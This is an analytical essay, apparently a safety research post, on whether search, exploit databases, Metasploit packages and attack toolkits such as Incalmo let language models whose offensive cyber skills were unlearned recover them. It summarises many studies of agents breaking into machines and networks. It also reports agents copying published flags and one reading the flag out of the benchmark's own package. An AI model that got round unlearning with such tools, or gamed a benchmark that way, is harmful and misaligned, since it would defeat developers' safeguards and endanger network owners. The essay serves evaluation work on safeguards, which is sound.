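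Under either reading, the fall isn't evidence that unlearning withstands tools. If the pages lacked the deleted authors, the search could only return material about other people. If the pages included them, search failed for both groups of authors, because it also halved the score for the authors the models were supposed to remember, who were in the store under both descriptions. Lin and colleagues caution that the low scores for these remembered authors limit what the experiment can show about recovery through tools. They also tested the intact models only without memory or search, so the recovered share can't be calculated from their tables.

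The logs show that Llama called the search tool on 96% of the questions about deleted authors after two of the three unlearning methods, yet it scored worse than it had without the tool. Qwen left 25% to 58% of these questions blank, depending on the method. One model described the wrong author's childhood. Small models can be poor at using search results, and unlearning may make them worse. A developer who saw only the score for the deleted subject might think the agent was safe when it was malfunctioning.

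### When a model cannot read what it finds

Unlearning can damage a model's ability to use a text it is given. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* by making two models, with two billion and eight billion parameters, unlearn facts about invented authors. They then asked the models about those facts, with a passage containing the answer in the prompt, and a language model graded the replies from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.81 and 0.84 after unlearning with NPO. After RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the forgotten subject, they produced gibberish and scored 0.00 and 0.05.

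For invented authors, this settles how an RMU model responds to text on a forgotten subject. Chen and colleagues didn't test RMU, and their 80% might have been far lower if they had. It is still unknown whether a scanner's report would cause the same collapse.

The same researchers remedied this by adding a third term to the loss, which trains the unlearned model to answer as the original model would whenever the passage is in the prompt. RMU's scores rose to 0.99 and 0.97, while the models still failed almost completely without the passage. The added term is meant for copyrighted or personal material that a user may legitimately supply. A developer trying to remove exploitation skill would have reason to leave it out, but a model that fails when given a description of an attack is of little use to an administrator who has to read one to fix a server.

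Filtering material out of the training data doesn't cause this breakdown. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models knew little about the subject but kept their general abilities. They also learned the subject slowly, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, which made them much more resistant to retraining than unlearned models usually are.

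O'Brien and colleagues then used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Each question would be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed the knowledge without affecting the models' ability to understand text about it.

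Filtering alone did not stop the models from answering when the abstract in the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does, did stop them. Circuit breaking alone soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, whereas filtering lasted. Further training on the biological material, followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt, defeated every defence they tried.

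### From facts to procedures

All these tests removed information that a model can repeat or select once it has read it. A write-up, a public account of how someone solved a security problem, might explain a flaw and how to exploit it, but the agent still has to make the method work on its own target. Agents would therefore probably recover a smaller share of exploitation skill than of facts, though how much smaller is unclear.

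Studies of agents with and without write-ups provide some evidence, although none used unlearned models. They rely on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or puzzle to obtain a secret string called the flag. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) gave six models 658 such challenges. In one condition, the models also received public write-ups, with the flags removed, for the 150 challenges that had them.

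All six models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest, went from solving 36.2% of the challenges to 46.4%, and Qwen3-14B, the weakest, went from 12.9% to 21.1%. Claude's gain was about 67 challenges. If all the gains came from the 150 challenges with write-ups, Claude's success rate on those rose by about 45 percentage points and Qwen's by about 36. Being told the method evidently helps a lot. Gains were smaller on challenges that require taking control of a compiled program, where Claude went from 14.7% to 20.9% and Qwen from 1.8% to 4.9%.

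The write-ups did not close the gap between Qwen3-14B and Claude, which was 23 points without them and 25 points with them. On RWKU, by contrast, tools reduced the gap between the unlearned and intact models from 13 points to 6. But Qwen3-14B lags behind Claude in programming and planning as well as in security knowledge, and a successful unlearning method would remove only the security knowledge. An unlearned version of a strong model should therefore use a write-up much better than Qwen3-14B could. How close it came to the intact model would depend on whether unlearning had also damaged its ability to debug or to understand descriptions of attacks.

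*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports tests of an agent with parts removed one at a time. Without retrieved hints, the agent solved 14 fewer challenges on a set of school-level problems. Failures to identify the flaw rose by only six, so the hints had helped at a later step in the other eight. When the agent kept the hints but had only a basic command line instead of its fuller set of tools, its success rate fell from 73% to 61%. Retrieved knowledge and tools contributed about equally, and neither fully replaced the other.

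Open web search appears more powerful because it lets agents find published solutions to benchmark challenges. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added it to an existing agent and raised the agent's score on a benchmark of past contests from 12.59% to 24.07%. The agent's logs contained 71 cases in which it had relied on a published solution. It had copied the flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from there. Copying a flag only retrieves a fact and takes no exploitation skill. Flags from past contests are on the web because the contests are over, but an attacker can't look up the contents of a company's private database.

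Contests that are still running have no published solutions. Lee and colleagues entered agents using models from 2024 and 2025 in five of them, and the agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on the old benchmark. The live challenges may have been harder, but telling two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the benchmark's challenges cut their combined score on it from 13.6% to 9.7%, which suggests that they were also recalling solutions from training.

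Newer models still get some flags without exploiting a vulnerability. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* audited the agents' logs step by step and found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the flags obtained, depending on the benchmark. The rest include flags left exposed in the challenge and flags recalled from training. Counting only flags with an exploit behind them lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. Measuring the recovered share for offensive skill would require the same kind of audit, because an unlearned agent that copies a flag gets the same score as one that has regained the skill.

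Retrieval can also return code. *CRAKEN* (2025) describes an agent with one database of 1,298 write-ups, meant to improve its reasoning and planning, and another of 135 attack payloads written as short scripts. A script leaves the agent less code to write, and the agent can even use a packaged exploit without understanding the code.

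## Exploit frameworks and exploit databases as ready-made skill

A packaged exploit contains finished code that triggers a flaw and turns it into control of the target. The user fills in a few settings that differ between targets, such as the machine's address and the port its software uses. The package usually lists the versions the contributor wrote the code for, and many packages include a check that probes the target for signs of the flaw before the attack runs. Metasploit's packages share one interface, so a user who has learned to run one can run most of the others.

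The user still has to identify the target's software, choose and set up a package, and work out why an attack failed. The last job is the hardest for someone who doesn't understand the exploit. If nothing happens, the owner may have installed the patch, the version may differ slightly from the listed ones, a firewall may have blocked the connection, or the user may have mistyped a setting. Each cause needs a different response, and the error message often doesn't show which one is responsible.

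Models often make mistakes even at the setup stage. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models and three agent systems on practice machines. Tools such as Metasploit accept only exact commands, and the models kept inventing commands or getting the syntax wrong, even after feedback that should have corrected them. On tasks with known vulnerabilities, every system needed a person to step in at least once. The system that needed the least help looked up reference material before writing a command, which an unlearned model could also do.

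### Repairing raw exploit code

Code from an exploit database or a code-sharing site contains the method but often lacks what else is needed to run it. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much work it takes to supply what is missing. They wanted to give the agent they were building, TermiAgent, exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub. The programs they found had no standard way to start them, and many had incomplete instructions or none.

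Their software has a language model read everything in an exploit's folder and fill in a form with more than ten entries, including the programming language, the libraries the code needs, its settings and the steps for running it. From the form, the software builds a self-contained environment for the exploit and a short manual for the agent. This fully automated process produced 1,378 packages from 2,185 folders covering 694 vulnerabilities. It succeeded for more than 90% of the simplest exploits, which needed only a manual, and for 64% of the scripts, which also needed an environment.

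A package that builds may still fail to work. For each of 30 vulnerabilities, Mai and colleagues picked one exploit at random and tried it by hand on a vulnerable machine, and 19 of the 30 worked. They then repeated the process, leaving out one entry from the form each time. Without the list of code libraries, 84% of packages still built but none of the attacks worked. Without the settings, 7 of 30 worked. The attack method was the same throughout, so the failures came from ordinary software problems.

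Much of the work of repairing raw exploit code is therefore general programming, which developers want an unlearned model to keep. Such a model might get a broken exploit running even if it couldn't write one, as long as it can still read exploit code. A model unlearned with RMU might not be able to.

### GPT-4 and 15 published vulnerabilities

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of agents on published vulnerabilities. A one-day vulnerability is a known one that a system's owner hasn't yet patched. The researchers rebuilt 15 of them in an isolated environment, including flaws in websites, Python packages and software for managing containers (sealed-off environments for running programs). Their agent was a model with 91 lines of code around it, and it could use a web browser, a command line, web search,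 a file editor and a way to run code. It had five attempts at each flaw.

When GPT-4 received the CVE description, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one attempt, and its success rate for a single attempt was 40%. Without the description, it exploited one flaw (7%), though it identified the right vulnerability in five cases. The paper reports a 55.6% identification rate for the 11 flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. The nine other models, GPT-3.5 and eight open ones, exploited none of the flaws even with the description.

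Fang and colleagues also report 0% for ZAP, a scanner for web applications, and for Metasploit. This is weak evidence about what a packaged exploit can do, because they ran Metasploit as a scanner. They could not run either program on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they note that neither can exploit a vulnerability on its own. The agent's listed tools did not include Metasploit, so the experiment did not test an agent with an exploit library, which is the combination that matters most for an unlearned model.

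The agent may have had ready-made exploits. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the US government's vulnerability database. He argued that the agent, which could search the web, was probably combining existing code rather than devising attacks. When he gave GPT-4 the CVE description of one flaw but no web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security executive who saw "no real evidence" in the paper. The researchers withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and did not publish the agent's logs, so outsiders could not check how often the agent had copied an exploit.

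Rohlf's explanation would account for the large effect of the description, since a CVE number or product name is a good search term. If he is right, the 87% mostly measures the ability to find and run an exploit, which unlearning might barely affect. The nine models that failed had the same tools, including search, but Fang and colleagues thought they were much worse at using tools. Exploits on the web therefore help only a model with enough general ability to use them.

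Models have since become much better at writing exploits. In 2026 the security company Forescout reported that half of the models it tested could produce working exploits on their own. One of the two strongest was Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. In 2024, every open model had scored zero. On *ExploitGym*, which tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120, with their safeguards switched off. Agents have also become less dependent on a description of the vulnerability. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024) reprints the abstract of a follow-up paper in which teams of agents exploited real flaws that nobody had described to them.

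*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) assessed 20 agents and found that they still had significant difficulty turning reports of web vulnerabilities into working exploits. But a strong model now has much more exploit-writing skill to lose through unlearning than GPT-4 did. A packaged exploit increasingly just saves time for an intact model, but it may be the only way an unlearned model can exploit a target.

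### An agent with and without its exploit collection

Mai and colleagues tested what a collection of exploits contributes by removing it. They ran TermiAgent against 230 target machines, each running one service with a known vulnerability and up to seven harmless services. They told the agent only the range of network addresses. The agent succeeded on a machine if it obtained a command prompt there in at least one of five attempts.

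Running on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, TermiAgent broke into 118 of the 230 machines. Without the packages made from GitHub code, it broke into 83, a drop of 30%. It apparently still had the 1,077 Metasploit exploits that its makers had also supplied, so the drop shows only what the GitHub packages added to them. Without either collection, it would probably have broken into even fewer machines.

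The way TermiAgent manages its notes mattered more. It keeps them in a tree, with a branch for each service and each line of attack, and shows the model only those relevant to its current step. When the researchers showed the model all the notes, the agent lost 79 of its successes. A model with a full stock of exploits can fail to break into even a single machine through a known flaw because it loses track of what it has found.

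Exchanging the model made surprisingly little difference:

| Model running TermiAgent | Machines broken into, of 230 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 137 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 |
| Qwen3-30B | 118 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion parameters) | 128 |
| GPT-5 | 91 |

Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model small enough for a laptop, did at least as well as models many times its size. With the same model, an older agent, VulnBot, broke into only one machine. The two agents differ in more than their exploits, so the packaged exploits don't explain the whole gap. But Qwen3-4B probably couldn't write most of these exploits itself. Above a modest level of general ability, exploitation skill seems to have stopped limiting the result because the toolchain supplied it.

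This test is the most favourable case for packages. Its 30 vulnerabilities all let an attacker run commands remotely, affect open-source software, and have exploit code on GitHub, where the collection came from. The targets had no defenders, and the test ended at the first command prompt, before any of the work that follows a break-in.

### More tools and more documents

A stored exploit also determined whether one system succeeded in a test by Peng and colleagues. Fifteen systems, all running on the same DeepSeek model, each made two attempts to attack a web server with a published flaw. This was the test in which more than half of the runs ended with the right CVE but no working exploit. The agents in those runs read files on the server but never tried to run commands. Eight runs succeeded. Only CTFSOLVER succeeded both times. It had an exploit for this flaw in its store, and it failed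 when the researchers removed the store.

CTFSOLVER's scaffold runs its stored exploits against every page it discovers, so the model doesn't have to recognise which one fits. Systems such as Incalmo go further and carry out whole steps of an attack for the model. When Peng and colleagues replaced the DeepSeek model with stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger models exploited the flaw fairly reliably. The stored exploit therefore made up for the difference between a middling model and a strong one on this one flaw.

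Stores of general reference material did much less. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base from six systems, and four of them scored higher without it. One of them, Cruiser, rose from 42 points to 57. Its store contained example passwords, and the agent stuck to their patterns and failed to log in. Without the examples, it found the right password through its own attempts. Other agents wasted time on a type of flaw that a retrieved document described but the target didn't have. Most of the agents rarely consulted their stores. A package that fits the target saves the model work, but with a reference text the model must judge whether it fits, and that requires knowledge of attacks.

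Adding tools did not help much either. Peng and colleagues found that a system called CyberStrike scored 58 out of a possible 130 with 115 tools and 55 with 30. The difference equals one extra success on a medium-difficulty challenge, so it could easily be chance. On one challenge, the version with 115 tools failed without ever using the tool made for that flaw, while the version with 30 succeeded.

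Specialised tools may still be useful to an unlearned model despite the near-tie. When the reduced system lacked a tool, it wrote its own code, and general-purpose Python made up 11% of its tool calls on easy challenges and 29% on medium ones. Its model had lost no offensive skill, so it could partly replace the missing tools. A model that could no longer write such code might have fallen further behind with the smaller toolset, but nobody has run that comparison.

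### Failures that tools fix

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail, to find out how much they could gain from better tooling. They ran five existing systems on three sets of targets and examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each system. Two researchers classified the failures separately, then settled their disagreements.

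They called 42% of the failures capability gaps. In these runs the agent typically described the right approach but failed to carry it out, because it lacked a tool or a fact, wrote a faulty command, or misread the output. The other 58% were complexity barriers. In these runs the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed, and had often used the tools successfully earlier in the run, but it forgot a password it had found, stuck to a bad route, kept collecting information without acting on it, or completed separate steps without connecting them.

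Deng and colleagues checked the classification by giving one of the systems, PentestGPT, the tool documentation it had lacked. Its completion rate on 104 web security challenges rose from 27% to 38%. These challenges usually take one to three steps, and better tooling resolved 68% of the failures on them. On a practice company network of five Windows machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tooling.

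The researchers then built a new agent, PentestGPT v2. Its tool layer gives the model 38 security tools with clearly defined inputs and outputs, ready-made sequences that try an alternative when a tool fails, and a searchable store of manuals and known vulnerabilities. The store contains no solutions to the test challenges. A planner estimates how hard each line of attack is and abandons hopeless ones, and a separate memory keeps passwords and other findings. They added these parts one after another, with GPT-5.2 as the model:

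| Version of the agent | Web challenges completed | Single machines fully controlled, of 13 | Network machines broken into, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer added 14 points on the web challenges and none on the network. The starting version already had a command line, so some of the gain probably came from easier access to tools it could already run. The network had only five machines, so a small benefit from the tool layer could have gone unnoticed there. No version had the planner without the tool layer, so it is unclear whether the planner would have helped as much without good tools.

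Unlearning would mainly add capability gaps, because it removes facts, techniques and perhaps commands, which tools and manuals can supply. Complexity barriers already stop intact models. If unlearning does not harm planning and memory, these barriers should stop the intact and unlearned models at about the same point in a long attack. Tools could then recover a large share of the lost performance on a company network even though neither model gets far.

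Deng and colleagues also found that the five older systems performed more alike as models improved. With GPT-4o, the best system completed 39% of the web challenges and the worst 27%. With GPT-5, the figures were 49% and 40%. They attribute this partly to newer models already knowing the security tools that older scaffolds had to explain. Unlearning could remove that knowledge from a strong model, but scaffolds that explain the tools already exist.

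### Where a package is enough

A package replaces missing skill best when the flaw is published, the software is a standard installation of a listed version, and the target accepts ordinary connections. TermiAgent's small models worked under these conditions. The target as a whole can be unfamiliar, since PentestGPT v2 could handle known techniques in a new arrangement. Deng and colleagues entered it in a live contest in 2025, with 13 newly released machines and no published solutions. It took control of all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top difficulty category.

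A version change can break a package in ways that take different skills to fix. If a web page has moved or a library is missing, ordinary programming is enough. If the exploit relies on the program's memory layout, a minor update can change that layout, and adapting the exploit requires understanding the attack. An unlearned model could often make the first kind of repair but not the second. Deng and colleagues did not test attacks on compiled programs, where the second problem is most common, so their results may overstate how well the tools work.

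Unusual set-ups cause trouble even when the vulnerability is fully described. GPT-4 failed on one of the 15 flaws in the 2024 experiment because it couldn't work the menus of the target's web interface. It failed on another whose description was in Chinese, although Rohlf judged the exploit in that description easy to extract and use. Neither obstacle has much to do with hacking, and today's models would probably overcome both. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to compromise is harder to dismiss, because it ran a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent recognised the service but had nothing useful in its store, and it gave up after trying three times to find a weakness with generated inputs.

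Most published vulnerabilities have no packaged exploit. Mai and colleagues counted 31,332 flaws from 2015 to 2025 that might let an attacker run commands remotely. Their two exploit collections together covered at most 1,545, about 5%. They left out exploits for Windows services and those that need a person at the screen, so the true share is higher, and probably higher still for widely used software, where researchers and criminals concentrate their effort. The public record of the remaining flaws may be only a paragraph of description. A strong model with its exploitation skill intact can sometimes turn that paragraph into an exploit, so removing the skill should make the most difference for these flaws.

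## Planning an attack while a toolkit carries it out

An attack on a company has to continue beyond the first machine, where TermiAgent's test ended, and prewritten software can do much of that work too. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that carries out the technical steps of an attack on a network while a language model decides which step comes next. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, used only models that still had their exploitation skill. Their experiment is still the closest published test of what a model without that skill could do with good tools, because the model never has to exploit anything itself.

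### How Incalmo divides the work

In Incalmo, the model writes short programs that request any of five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher rights on a machine, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. Software with no language model in it turns each request into commands. If the model asks to move to a particular server, the software looks up the flaws already found there, searches its own library or Metasploit's for a matching exploit, and runs it, so the model doesn't have to know how the exploit works.

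Three services in Incalmo support this. One keeps a structured record of the machines, programs and passwords found, which the model can query. Another searches that record for routes through the network. The third keeps control of captured machines, so that the toolkit doesn't have to break in again for every command. Incalmo therefore supplies more than exploits. Its record and route search also help the model keep track of what it has found, which Deng and colleagues showed agents often fail to do on long attacks.

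One of the test networks is modeled on the credit bureau Equifax's network in 2017, when attackers got in through a known flaw in two web servers, found unencrypted passwords on one of them, and used those to reach 48 databases. In the simulation, Claude Sonnet 4 asked for a scan, and the toolkit reported two vulnerable web servers. The model chose one and the toolkit broke in, but access to that server didn't help. The model then tried the other, asked for a search of its files, and learned that the toolkit had found passwords for the databases. It asked the toolkit to move to each database and then copy the data, and the toolkit worked out a route for the copying. The model had to give up on the first server and recognize how the passwords could be used, which takes some idea of how break-ins proceed but no understanding of the flaw in the web servers.

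### Results on forty networks

Singer and colleagues tested the toolkit on MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks they built, each with 22 to 50 machines. They designed ten by hand, basing some on reports of real attacks and others on layouts from earlier research. A program generated the other thirty by creating subnetworks, adding machines, and placing security flaws and carelessly stored passwords among them. It also checked that every target was reachable. The attacker's goal was to steal certain files or gain full control of certain machines.

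Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. A network counted as a success if the system obtained at least one of the critical files or machines in at least one trial. The comparison system was the same model, Sonnet 4, with a command line on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard security tools. The researchers wrote its prompt with an expert at a leading AI company.

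Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with the toolkit and on 3 with the command line. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks with the toolkit and on none with the command line. Successful attacks with the toolkit took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

The success criterion is generous, since one file from one database is enough. Sonnet 4 with the toolkit obtained all the target data on 9 of the 40 networks and at least half on 21, while the command-line version never got more than 24% on any network. In some trials with the toolkit, the model stopped after its first successful theft, although a query to the route search would have shown that more data was within reach. The three networks where it got nothing required a scan from inside the network as well as one from outside, and the model apparently did not grasp that a scan from a different place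 can reveal different machines. This is ordinary networking knowledge, which a model might also lose when exploitation skill is removed from it.

Singer and colleagues also studied the logs to find out why the models did so badly with the command line. On the two networks where the command-line set-up did best, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to any working attack, depending on the model. It also got 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks wrong. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote an elaborate exploit for the flaw in the Equifax servers, and the exploit failed. When an exploit did work, the model tended to reuse it for every later command, which became less reliable with each additional machine in the chain. The model was also hindered by the length of its own notes. In one run, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens for it to read, and the output of a single command was more than 30,000 characters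 of file paths.

### Taking the toolkit apart

The researchers ran further tests on ten of the networks to find out which part of the toolkit was doing the work:

| Set-up | Model | Networks with a success, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Caldera | None | 0 |
| Command line | Sonnet 4 | 2 |
| 19 small stored actions | Each of ten models | 0 |
| Full toolkit | Each of ten models | 6 to 9 |

Caldera is an open-source program from the non-profit MITRE for rehearsing network attacks. It has more than 1,000 actions and several strategies for choosing among them, none of which uses a language model. It often chose badly, and frequently attacked the machine it was running on. Incalmo uses components from Caldera to control captured machines, so some of the same software works well once a language model directs it. This leaves an unlearned model the task of directing the attack. A developer who could remove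 a model's ability to do that would prevent more than one who removed its ability to write exploits.

Another version split the five large tasks into 19 small actions, such as reading a file or launching a specific stored exploit. The models could still query the record and the route search, but they had to put the steps together themselves. None of the ten models obtained anything from any of the ten networks. Stored exploits were enough for small models against single machines in TermiAgent's tests, but here they helped only after other software had combined them into larger steps. The limited set of actions may have hurt the results, because Sonnet 4 had succeeded on two of these networks with a plain command line.

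Removing the models' access to the record and the route search had a milder effect. With the five tasks still available, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full toolkit. The prewritten components could still use both services, so the test measures only what the models gained from seeing the information themselves.

The choice of model mattered much less than the toolkit. The ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Small models with the toolkit succeeded on 9 of the 10 networks between them, while large models with the command line succeeded on 2. On the Equifax network, Haiku 3.5 with the toolkit copied every database, while the much larger Sonnet 4 with the command line got a single file. Haiku did plan less well, and in one trial on another network it lost 35 minutes by infecting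 all 15 web servers twice.

A model must still be capable enough to use the toolkit, however. Singer and colleagues tested both open and closed models and saw meaningful results only from the closed ones. In their command-line tests, models such as Llama 3 did not follow instructions or run commands correctly. Most published unlearning work uses similar small open models, so the toolkit might not have helped those models at all. By 2026, open models had become far more capable.

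These figures allow a rough estimate of the recovered share. GPT-4o obtained nothing from the ten networks with a command line. With the toolkit, no model succeeded on fewer than 6, and the best result was 9. If GPT-4o were an unlearned copy of the best model, its recovered share would be at least:

(6 − 0) ÷ (9 − 0) ≈ 67%

GPT-4o is a different model, with different strengths and weaknesses. The calculation's "no tools" case also includes the many ordinary security programs that came with the command line.

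In a last variation, the researchers replaced the prewritten components with language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack, and other copies of it carried out the tasks, with at most ten steps for each. The system failed on all three test networks with all five components replaced, but with only one replaced it could succeed on all three, depending on which one. One of the components Sonnet 3.5 could replace was the one that moves between machines, which has to find and run exploits. Singer and colleagues report similar results for Sonnet 4. A model can therefore be good enough at each step on its own and still fail at the whole sequence, because an error in one step spoils the ones after it.

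### Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax network

In 2026 Anthropic published a stage-by-stage comparison of three set-ups on the Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5 with a command line spent a long time exploring its starting machine, concluded the environment was "too restricted", and stopped without scanning the target network. The same model with Incalmo found the passwords for all 48 databases and copied the data.

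In the third set-up, Sonnet 4.5 had only a command line. It scanned a web server in about two minutes, recognised the software, recalled the flaw and wrote a working exploit, which it used to reach the databases and copy at least two of them. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account that the model did this "without needing to look it up or iterate on it". Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had produced an exploit for the Equifax servers that failed in Singer and colleagues' test.

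Sonnet 4.5's weights already held the knowledge of a particular flaw and the ability to exploit it, which Sonnet 3.5 got from the toolkit. Unlearning is supposed to remove both. After unlearning, Sonnet 4.5 would presumably need either the toolkit or a web search, which would be enough because public exploits for such a famous flaw are easy to find.

Even the intact model was unreliable. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax network in 2 of 5 trials, and without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 networks Anthropic used. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which covers the same networks, describes the five failures as a sign of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run an attack mostly by itself. It also predicts that specialised toolkits will "become less necessary" as models improve. At that point, though, the older Sonnet 4 with the toolkit was still well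 ahead of Sonnet 4.5 without it (37 of 40 networks against 4 of 9), to the extent that the two results can be compared.

### Is an older model like an unlearned one?

Nobody has run Incalmo with an unlearned model, but Sonnet 3.5 might serve as a stand-in. Anthropic concluded from the comparison that Sonnet 3.5 could reason strategically once the toolkit handled the lower-level actions, but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself. Cleanly removing offensive knowledge from a strong model would similarly leave it able to follow the logic of an attack but unable to carry out the steps. If the comparison holds, the Equifax result suggests that a good toolkit would restore nearly all of the lost capability for known vulnerabilities. That estimate might even be too low, since an unlearned version of a current model would plan better than Sonnet 3.5.

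But Sonnet 3.5 failed at the command line before it needed any exploitation skill. It never looked for the target network, and it mistook its surroundings for a locked-down system. A strong model that had lost its knowledge of exploits would still know how to look for other machines and would be less likely to give up. Without the toolkit, it would probably get further than Sonnet 3.5 did, so the toolkit would add less than the comparison suggests.

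Sonnet 3.5 also knew about attacks. In the test with replaced components, it handled movement between machines on all three networks, including Equifax's. It may have run existing exploits rather than written its own, but it had to recognise which ones were suitable, and an unlearned model might not be able to do that.

Unlearning may also damage planning. Incalmo's five tasks follow the stages in the Cyber Kill Chain and in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue behind Lang and colleagues' test. A developer who unlearned every category in that test would remove the ideas Incalmo's planner uses. Incalmo's instructions explain the five tasks to the model at the start, so a model that can still understand them would regain those ideas. But a model unlearned with RMU might respond to the instructions with gibberish.

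These differences have opposing effects of unknown size. Sonnet 3.5 couldn't complete the attack at a command line but could with a toolkit. That result is a poor basis for estimating how much of a strong model's ability would return after unlearning.

### Conditions that favoured the toolkit

Incalmo handles only known vulnerabilities for which its library or Metasploit's has an exploit. Every target in MHBench can be reached through known flaws and careless configuration, and the same team chose these weaknesses and wrote Incalmo's components. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 summary of an earlier version that the researchers had built some of the tools "specifically with these research scenarios in mind", and that threatening real networks would require new tools. The planner had not seen the individual networks before, so the result does show that it can cope with an unfamiliar layout.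 It does not show how often a real network has a complete chain of flaws that the library covers. Mai and colleagues' count of packaged exploits suggests that this may be uncommon, although a company's most exposed software is more likely to be covered.

Companies rarely publish details of their networks, and Singer and colleagues call MHBench a best effort based on public sources. Peng and colleagues single out another practice network, GOAD, for resembling a company that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines. They also note that networks with many machines are expensive to build and maintain, which helps explain why there are so few tests like this one.

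The simulated networks also had no defenders, so an attack that set off every alarm counted the same as a quiet one. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues added defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). Their attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the cybersecurity scaffold CAI instead of Incalmo, and it had an hour for each attack on versions of the MHBench networks. When nobody was defending, it captured all 6 flags on a 6-machine version of the Equifax network. On a company network with 30 machines, it captured 20 of 30.

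The researchers then put AI agents in charge of the defence. With one defending agent on every machine, or a single agent with administrator rights over the whole network, the attacker captured nothing on either network. With a defender on only one machine, the attacker lost little on the larger network, because it could use other servers with the same flaw. But a real company would not accept the side effects of the defences that stopped the attacker completely. On the 30-machine network, the defending agents set firewall rules so strict that nobody could reach the servers, presumably including legitimate users.

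Incalmo has not been tested against defenders. They may stop it more easily than a strong model with a command line, because a prewritten component can't adapt when the route it relies on is blocked. The planner can choose another target, but it can't repair a component that no longer works.

### Newer models without the toolkit

Opus 4.6 in that experiment had Metasploit and other standard tools but none of Incalmo's larger tasks. It captured 67 of 164 flags across eight undefended networks. It captured every flag on the four small and medium-sized networks, 20 of 30 and 8 of 25 on two larger ones, and apparently none on the other two. A much smaller model, made by the company that develops the scaffold and employs most of the researchers, captured no flags at all. Small models had done well on networks of this type with Incalmo, so the toolkit probably still matters a great deal to weaker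 models. The comparison is loose because the networks and time limits differed. Singer and colleagues also warned that later models might learn their published networks in training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a different simulated company, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up as a standard agent with the tools in Kali Linux and some additional security tools, so the agent has to put the steps together itself. Claude Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests, according to *It was in the system card*, onyxdigital's blog post about Anthropic's documentation for the model.

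Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, so it is a better stand-in than Sonnet 3.5 for a model whose developer left that training out. Its results suggest that leaving out this training gives little protection against multi-step attacks that use known tools on weakly defended networks. They are weaker evidence about unlearning, which is also meant to remove what a model has read about exploits.

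A toolkit can still save a strong model a lot of work. The most expensive Incalmo run used about 5.8 million tokens, while AISI allows up to 100 million for each attempt on The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. The networks differ, so the ratio doesn't measure the toolkit's effect, but a difference this large would matter to attackers with many targets.

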